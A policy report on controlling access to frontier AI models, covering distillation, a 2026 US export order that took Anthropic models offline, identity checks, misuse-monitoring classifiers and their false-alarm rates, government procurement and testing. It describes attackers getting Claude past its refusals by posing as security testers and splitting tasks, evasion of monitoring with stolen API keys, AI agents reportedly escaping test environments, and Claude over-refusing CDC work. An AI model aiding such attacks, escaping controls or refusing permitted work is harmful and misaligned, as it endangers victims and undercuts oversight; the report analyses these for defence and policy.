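Distillation is harder to prevent by checking who users are, because someone training a competing model needs only a large number of answers, which a model on general sale can supply. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors, but distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal.

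In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as standard practice. Even if it is, the companies may have broken the terms of their access. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

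### Nationality as a test of admission

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. US export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens, so an engineer with a green card could have kept using the models while a colleague on a work visa could not. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

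Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the models launched, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's email address, payment card and location don't reveal their nationality, and the order covered foreigners inside the United States. Mythos 5 had only a small group of approved partners, but Anthropic could approve a company without knowing the nationality of each employee who logged in.

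#### The legal basis

The government relied on export control law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against exports that could reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

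A more basic problem is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology or its source code is released to them. Someone who sends Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

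Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds weak one reply the government could make, that distillation makes access equivalent to release because a rival with enough answers can copy some of what the model does. With enough effort, an engineer can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rule on releases to foreigners expressly excludes compiled code. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing a compiled program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should do so for sharing a chatbot's answers.

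In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough that some dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might qualify as controlled information. But blocking all foreign use on that basis would be justified only if Fable's safeguards were failing to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

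Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described this as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic ran this test itself, but it was specific enough for others to repeat. If Anthropic is right, barring foreigners from Fable kept very little from them.

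Four members of Congress from both parties also questioned the department's procedure. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

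#### How access returned, and what the ban cost

On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Two weeks after basing access on nationality, the government had gone back to approving organisations. Some users therefore regained access to Mythos 5 before anyone regained access to Fable 5, even though Fable had the stronger safeguards. The government could approve Mythos users by name, which it could not do for the general public.

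The same day, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its own new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had asked for this, but no comparable order to OpenAI has been made public. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6.

The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to readmit the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

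Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". That is hard to accept at face value, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's other models remained available. Legion's more convincing complaint is that it instantly lost a tool central to its work because of a dispute it had no part in.

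Defenders lost access too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown set back the cyber capabilities of US allies. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

Nationality was a poor test for the danger the government had in mind. Lutnick said he feared use of the model by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but the order also shut out Canadian programmers and allied security teams. A hostile intelligence service could still have tried to work through an American citizen or a stolen account. Checking nationality might be practical in a small programme with months to prepare, since users could show their passports when they join,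 but it would not reveal what they intend to do with the model.

### What checking costs legitimate users

Identity checks require people to give up some privacy. An individual applying to Anthropic's programme may have to provide a passport and a live selfie. Anthropic also requires data retention from everyone enrolled unless their organisation has an exemption, so the company can hold both a user's verified identity and a record of their security work. A record of research on unfixed flaws would be valuable to a thief.

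Checks also delay access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Approved customers who reach Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more business days. Even two days is long for a team dealing with a break-in, though not for a planned project. Applicants for the higher tiers can use a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it.

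These checks disadvantage small organisations and people working alone the most. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for its more powerful tiers, however skilled the applicant. A small testing firm without one of Anthropic's listed accreditations needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with professional certifications. An expert working alone who has just started a business meets neither condition. Large companies can often meet the requirements with documents they already have, such as an annual report or a security certificate.

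Rejected applicants may never learn why, because OpenAI does not let its support staff explain the checks behind a refusal or overrule the result. Daybreak also isn't available in every region. In August 2026, a user wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that their approved access had disappeared overnight and that the site then listed the account as unverified or ineligible. OpenAI has since apologised for a fault in its verification process that removed some individual accounts' access. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

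Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that work on open-source security, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidised access. Credits make the models cheaper for groups that can pass the checks, but they don't help a qualified researcher who lives in an excluded region or lacks the right paperwork.

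## Monitoring commercial use for misuse

Developers monitor how their models are used because checking users before they get access cannot show what they will do, and users of public products are barely checked. Software scores requests and answers for signs of misuse. The developer can block an answer, investigate or close the account behind it and, in serious cases, tell the authorities.

### From a suspicious request to a ban

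The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has described the detectors its members use. The simplest is a general-purpose language model that the developer asks whether a message is harmful. It is easy to set up and adjust, but it adds cost and delay to every check. A model trained as a classifier is usually cheaper to run and can check an answer while the main model is still writing it. Probes, which are cheaper still, read the main model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) and may reveal a problem when the visible text looks harmless. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of the model.

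If the score is high enough, the service can immediately withhold or change the answer, end the session, or pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable. Only these automatic responses are fast enough to stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, while later measures limit further damage.

A user can evade misuse checks by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, or by spreading the steps across several accounts. To catch this, the developer needs stored records of what an account or group of accounts did over days or weeks. Investigators can also search these records for a method of attack they have only just learned to recognise.

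On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees review flagged material when the automated classifier isn't confident enough or the context is complicated. The Frontier Model Forum considers human reviewers better at ambiguous cases, but they are slow and have to read material that customers may have thought was private.

Some developers also employ investigators for the most serious cases. Anthropic studied attackers' methods using 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team had identified these accounts, and Anthropic may have banned others that it did not study. Besides closing accounts, investigators may warn victims, share technical details with other companies and inform the authorities.

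### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is so rare that even a very accurate classifier produces far more false alarms than true ones. In a hypothetical example, a public service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which one in a million is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second company uses the same classifier on a channel for vetted users, who have 20,000 conversations a day.

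| Invented example, per day | Conversations | Harmful | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 10,000,000 | 10 | 9.5 | about 10,000 |
| Vetted channel, ordinary work | 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 20 |
| Vetted channel, security work | 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.019 | about 6,000 |

On the public service, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours a day. That would require over 100 people working eight-hour shifts to find nine or ten harmful conversations a day.

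Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching every harmful conversation, which would add only one true alarm every two days. Suppose a slower second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones. Each day, reviewers would then have about 100 false alarms and eight or nine true ones, which a small team can handle, but the service would miss roughly one more harmful conversation.

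The advantage of a small channel is that people can check every alarm. The vetted channel produces 20 false alarms a day, which one person can read in under two hours. But the alarms are no more reliable than before. If vetted users are as likely as anyone else to do harm, the channel has one harmful conversation and about a thousand false alarms every 50 days. If vetting works and they are less likely to do harm, an even smaller share of the alarms is real.

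That advantage disappears if the vetted users are security professionals, because writing exploits is part of their job. If their lawful work sets off the classifier 30% of the time, the channel produces 6,000 false alarms a day. A reviewer often can't tell from the request alone whether someone is testing a client's network or breaking into it. The reviewer needs to know who is asking, which systems they have permission to attack and what they did with the answers. The channel therefore has to rely mostly on identity checks and logs to detect misuse, rather than on the classifier as the public service did.

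Fable 5's classifiers give some idea of how real ones perform. Anthropic reports that they caught 99.3% of ExploitBench attempts and rerouted fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of those sessions must have been rerouted correctly, so the share with false alarms was lower still. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, 5% would be 500,000, which is too many for people to review, but rerouting doesn't require review. A developer can tolerate far more false alarms from a classifier that only gives some users a weaker answer than from one used to decide which accounts to investigate or ban.

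A developer cannot calculate a figure like that 99.3% for live traffic, because it cannot count the harmful conversations it missed.

### What the developer keeps, and for how long

OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs of business customers' API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. The logs may contain requests, answers and classifier results. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company normally deletes business customers' API requests and answers within 30 days, but it may keep them longer to enforce its usage policy.

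An investigator who learns of an attack two months later may therefore find that the ordinary records are gone. The exceptions help most when a safeguard flagged something at the time, because the developer then had a reason to keep the material.

Retention can be much longer in other products. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts of business users' sessions on their own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, are kept for six years unless the organisation has chosen a different period.

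#### Contracts that keep nothing

Many businesses don't want an AI company to store their source code or their clients' files. Under a zero data retention contract, the AI company doesn't keep requests or answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this to approved customers. It also offers them Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves their content out of its abuse monitoring logs.

Automated checks still apply to zero-retention customers, but OpenAI's staff cannot review the content afterwards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems then available for these customers evaluated each interaction separately. An attacker can exploit these limits by splitting a task into steps that each look innocent.

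From June 2026, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models applied even to customers with such contracts. Anthropic let them turn on retention for selected workspaces only, so the rest of their work could stay unrecorded.

On August 19, OpenAI announced that it was testing an alternative for businesses called Private Safety Processing, which looks for signs of misuse across related interactions without ending zero retention. If the system finds any, it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

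Two weeks later, Anthropic backed down. Businesses had complained that they could hardly use the company's best models with sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would eventually give these customers the privacy of zero retention. They would keep the records themselves, on their own servers or with certain cloud companies.

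Both designs address the problem of seeing only one interaction at a time, but they make it harder to check whether an alarm is real. In the invented example, about a thousand alarms were false for every real one, and someone had to read the conversations to tell which were real. A developer that receives only a signal can't do that. If the customer holds the records, the developer presumably needs the customer's help to read them. An honest company will want to help if a thief or a rogue employee has been using its account, but a front company set up by a criminal group won't.

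#### Cloud resale and intermediaries

When a cloud provider resells a model, the developer can lose all ability to monitor its use, unless the developer's data retention rules also apply on the cloud platform, as Anthropic's do for its strongest models.

When a company builds its own product on a developer's API, requests from thousands of people may all reach the developer through one account. Unless the company passes on an identifier for each person, the developer can't easily tell one persistent attacker from many unrelated users. Banning the account would also cut off everyone else who uses the product.

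### Attacks that monitoring caught

The best-documented case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

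The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run the attacks. Claude searched networks for weak points, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

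Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided the operation into technical tasks that looked routine on their own. These tactics worked long enough for the campaign to start. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second.

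Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It informed the authorities and, where appropriate, the organisations under attack. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began work on earlier detection. The report gives no start date, so readers cannot tell how long the campaign had run before Anthropic noticed it. Some of Claude's work continued across several days, and the attackers broke into at least a few organisations before Anthropic detected the campaign.

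Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the group had to check its results. This protection was accidental, and better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

#### Attackers using other people's accounts

By 2026, criminals and lone activists were working much like the state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected to Ukraine. Its AI agents repeatedly tested the group's malware against security products and rewrote it until it went undetected.

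The cases involving stolen API keys show a weakness in monitoring by account. An API key lets software use a customer's account, whether the customer or a thief is running that software. Associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software switched between the keys so that the attacks blended in with the real owners' traffic.

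An attacker using a stolen account looks to the developer like an established customer, one that may have passed every identity check. Monitoring can still detect a sudden change in the account's activity if the developer keeps enough history to know what was normal. If the real owner has a zero-retention contract, the thief's activity may not be stored either.

Another group tried to use stolen credentials to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days with similar methods. Anthropic says the group never reached the model and that none of these thieves broke into Anthropic's own systems.

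Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos to include in the report. This is encouraging, because Fable was open to the public and its safeguards were supposed to make it unattractive to attackers. But the public could use Fable for only about two months of the period the report covers, and Mythos had a small number of approved users. Attackers also had less reason to seek out Fable if older models already did what they needed, as these cases suggest.

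### Propaganda campaigns on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two covert influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both.

The Russian group appears to have controlled a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre employed local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The group also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The group's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

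During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, one fake recording featured a supposed employee of the state water company claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the campaign's impact 5 out of 6. Most campaigns it tracks get a 1 or 2.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to news sites. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors, and OpenAI rated this part of the campaign 4. They also produced batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone responded to them, and OpenAI rated that part 2.

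Press coverage of the report does not explain how OpenAI first noticed either group. The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, about 15 months, though the group may not have used ChatGPT for the earliest ones. Two of the Russian fakes date from March and May 2026, so that campaign lasted at least two months and probably longer. Both groups connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and the Russian group gained access even though OpenAI doesn't allow it from Russia.

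Once OpenAI was looking at the Russian accounts, it found that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Their discussions of wages, hiring and firing convinced OpenAI that they were running the research centre. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators' reports are poor evidence of the campaign's effect because they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The fact-checks and official denials are better evidence.

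Other groups have made the same mistake. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that probably originated in China, whose operators asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. A group that used ChatGPT only to correct its English would reveal much less to investigators. The published cases may therefore overrepresent careless operators.

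### Estimating what monitoring misses

Threat reports can't show how much misuse a developer has missed. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. If that rate rose next year, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more cases. Anthropic also warns that the cases it reports are unusual, because it chose them for being notable or new.

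Even when a developer catches a group misusing its models, it may see only a small part of what the group does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. One Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help with an influence operation against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user's prompts some weeks later indicated that the operation had gone ahead without it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found only one account belonging to an effort that appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and Chinese AI models. Monitoring gave outsiders a view of the operation, but neither it nor the refusal stopped the operation.

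A developer can test how much misuse its monitoring misses by hiring people to misuse its model in secret and counting how many of them the monitoring catches. Because the developer knows about every attempt, it can calculate a detection rate, at least for the methods the testers thought of.

Evidence from victims would help with unanticipated methods. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of how the Russian espionage group had spied on hotel guests through compromised wifi providers. As a hypothetical example, if Microsoft and other security firms knew of 50 attacks that used Claude, and Anthropic had independently found 20 of them, Anthropic's detection rate would be around 40%. Real figures would be hard to get because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Companies also share information about attacks, which helps defenders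 but makes it harder to know what each company would have found by itself.

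## Giving civilian government agencies access, for use and for testing

Civilian agencies get access to frontier models both to use them and to test them. Staff use the models for work such as drafting documents, writing code and searching records, and need them to be secure and predictable. Official testers study the models, often before they go on sale, and may ask for versions with the safeguards removed.

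### Security approval and what it leaves out

Before an agency puts its data into a cloud service, the service normally needs approval under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. FedRAMP has three main levels, based on how much harm a breach could do. The highest, FedRAMP High, is for unclassified data whose loss could be catastrophic, such as some police and health records. Assessors check who can log in, how the service encrypts data, what activity it logs and how the company would respond to a break-in. Other agencies can then reuse the approval.

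In June 2025, Claude received approval for FedRAMP High and for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes these as the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified information.

These checks protect an agency's data, but they do not test the model's answers. A model on an approved service can still invent a legal citation, give bad medical advice or refuse a reasonable request, so each agency has to test for these failures itself.

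### Buying for the whole government

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices for all agencies at once through a programme called OneGov. In August 2025, OpenAI offered agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each for a year. Anthropic matched the price, and Google charged 47 cents. In October 2026, GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland firm whose discounts run until September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

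Almost any agency can afford to try a model for a dollar. But a large purchase normally forces someone to justify the cost and compare alternatives, and a token price removes much of that pressure. Staff may depend on the product by the time the full price applies.

An agency that has deals with several developers depends less on any one of them. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that after President Trump's February 2026 order, the health department told its staff to stop using Claude, but ChatGPT and Gemini remained available.

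### Rules for high-impact uses

The main rules on agencies' use of AI come from two memos that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under the first, which covers buying AI, agencies are to avoid dependence on a single vendor and stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without permission. The second covers using AI, and its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. This can include AI used to decide who gets a benefit, but not AI used to summarise a meeting.

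For a high-impact use, an agency has to:

- test the system before relying on it, and assess its likely effects
- monitor it for faults while it is in use
- train the staff who operate it and keep a person able to intervene
- give people affected by a decision a way to appeal, where appropriate
- consult users and the public

Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously obstruct critical work, but has to report the waiver to OMB.

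These duties depend on how a model is used, so the same model can require an impact assessment in one office and carry none of these duties in another. This spares harmless tasks the paperwork, but each agency decides whether its own use is high-impact, and an agency in a hurry has a reason to decide that it is not.

No federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate contract bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

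### When safeguards block public work

An agency can also find a model too cautious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the CDC's access.

Anthropic says it acted promptly, but an email in its later exchange with the Pentagon still described the issue as "almost resolved". Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in court to defend the measures taken against Anthropic. The judge found nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC considered the limits malicious or careless, or was unhappy with the outcome.

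Loosening safeguards for one known agency is a sensible remedy and much safer than loosening them for everyone, though it makes that agency's accounts more valuable to a thief. The delay is a bigger worry, because a fix that takes weeks is of little use during an outbreak. An agency can find such refusals early by testing the model on a sample of its real questions before relying on the answers.

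### GSA's clause on lawful use

In March 2026, GSA proposed a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have let the government use the AI systems it bought for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule. The clause would also have barred those systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies, but it would not have required vendors to retrain a model or change its weights.

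Under that exception, a model could have kept the refusals it learned in training, but a developer that used classifiers to enforce its own policy would apparently have had to switch them off for government users. Without its classifiers, Fable 5 is close to Mythos 5, so an agency buying the public model could have ended up with something like the restricted one.

The draft also restricted monitoring. Its "eyes off" rules allowed a vendor's staff to read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government would see a log of each access. This protects the public's records from a vendor's employees, but it also makes it harder for a developer's investigators to check whether an alarm is real.

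Industry pushed back, and GSA removed both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June version limited the government to the purposes defined in the contract and to the model's commercially available features. The June version also replaced a flat ban on foreign AI with a duty to maximise the use of models from American companies.

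GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June and does not mention a return of the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals.

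GSA's AI contract clause overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer's usage policy can therefore limit an agency only where the policy doesn't conflict with the clause.

The final version strengthens the agency's control over the model. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and it may suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse. If a new filter refused legitimate questions like the CDC's, the vendor might have to report that too.

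### Why testers want models without safeguards

The main US government tester of AI models is part of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agency's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms. All the testing is voluntary.

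NIST, CAISI's parent institute, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. Developers often supply versions with "reduced or removed safeguards".

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its ability, and the public version to measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Suppose a model can complete 80 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 90 of them. If it completes eight of the ten it attempts, a tester using the public version records a score of 8%, but someone who steals the weights or finds a good jailbreak gets a model that can complete 80%. Testing only the public version could also hide a large jump in ability between two models if the newer one refused more often.

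The unprotected version is an obvious target for thieves, who have already gone after restricted and unreleased Claude models. In its announcement, NIST says the agreements support testing in classified environments but does not explain how the centre protects these models or who may use them. Evaluators from across the government can take part, which brings in expertise that a small office lacks but also adds people and accounts to secure.

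Developers can protect such a model by keeping it on their own servers and giving testers access through an API. They can then log every request and cut off a stolen account. But they can also see the questions, and in national security work a question may itself be secret. For example, someone testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may have to reveal something about the design to judge the answer. Running the model on a classified network keeps the questions secret and makes the model much harder to reach from outside, but the developer has to trust the government to guard it.

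### A tester that has stopped publishing

In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on the models it reviewed. The pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. In November, the centre was still not publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

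The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is filling in.

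Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the neglected centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but without published results, outsiders have little chance of noticing if anyone alters a finding.

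Other parts of the testing system are hidden too. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but it had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarks and for "trusted partners", a status with no established criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. One proposal in that piece is for NIST to publish criteria and for federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors. Those centres already do classified work, so they could check the benchmarks without making them public.

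There is a good case for keeping some test results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But that doesn't justify withholding all results. The UK AI Security Institute's results for Mythos 5, for example, became public without explaining how to carry out an attack.

### British and European testers

The UK institute also relies on developers' cooperation and can't block a release, which is why Fable 5 could go on sale before the institute's testers had finished.

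Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Tester | Basis for access | When it can test | What it can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (formerly CAISI) | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release | Warn the developer and other officials |
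| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary cooperation | Before and after release | Warn the developer and publish findings |
| European Commission | Law | Once a model is on the EU market; earlier is disputed | Restrict sales and impose fines |

The dispute in the last row may soon matter. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission would have its strongest powers only after a model goes on sale, when the model's weights may already be on many servers.

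Voluntary testing starts earlier, but a developer that expects an unfavourable result can decline to take part. American developers also have reason to be cautious because the Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre, forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. A company might hesitate to hand over an unprotected model if the findings could lead to another such order, though refusing could make officials more suspicious.

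### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. On December 3, Reuters reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

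The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An early start gives auditors time to learn how a company works, but it also lets the company pick an auditor, and perhaps agree on what the audit will cover, before it knows what the audit should check. The auditor's independence will depend on details such as who can dismiss it and whether it may publish its findings.

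Trump described the aim as "tremendous self-policing", and as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises. The testing centre would be a natural choice for this monitoring if it had more money and a permanent director. The deadlines also concern how developers control their own models, so they provide little information about how agencies use those models.

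### Who checks the agencies

Agencies know who their users are and can record what they ask, but someone else has to review those records and be able to act on them.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, are best placed to do this because they can demand internal documents. They can compare what an agency says about a system with what its staff did. But the president can remove them, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

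Courts are more independent, but they can act only after someone sues. A person who loses a benefit may not know that a model contributed to the decision, so the duty to offer an appeal helps only if the agency also tells people it used AI. Lawsuits can also reveal facts that an agency would not have published. The CDC's trouble with Claude is well documented largely because it came up in Anthropic's case.

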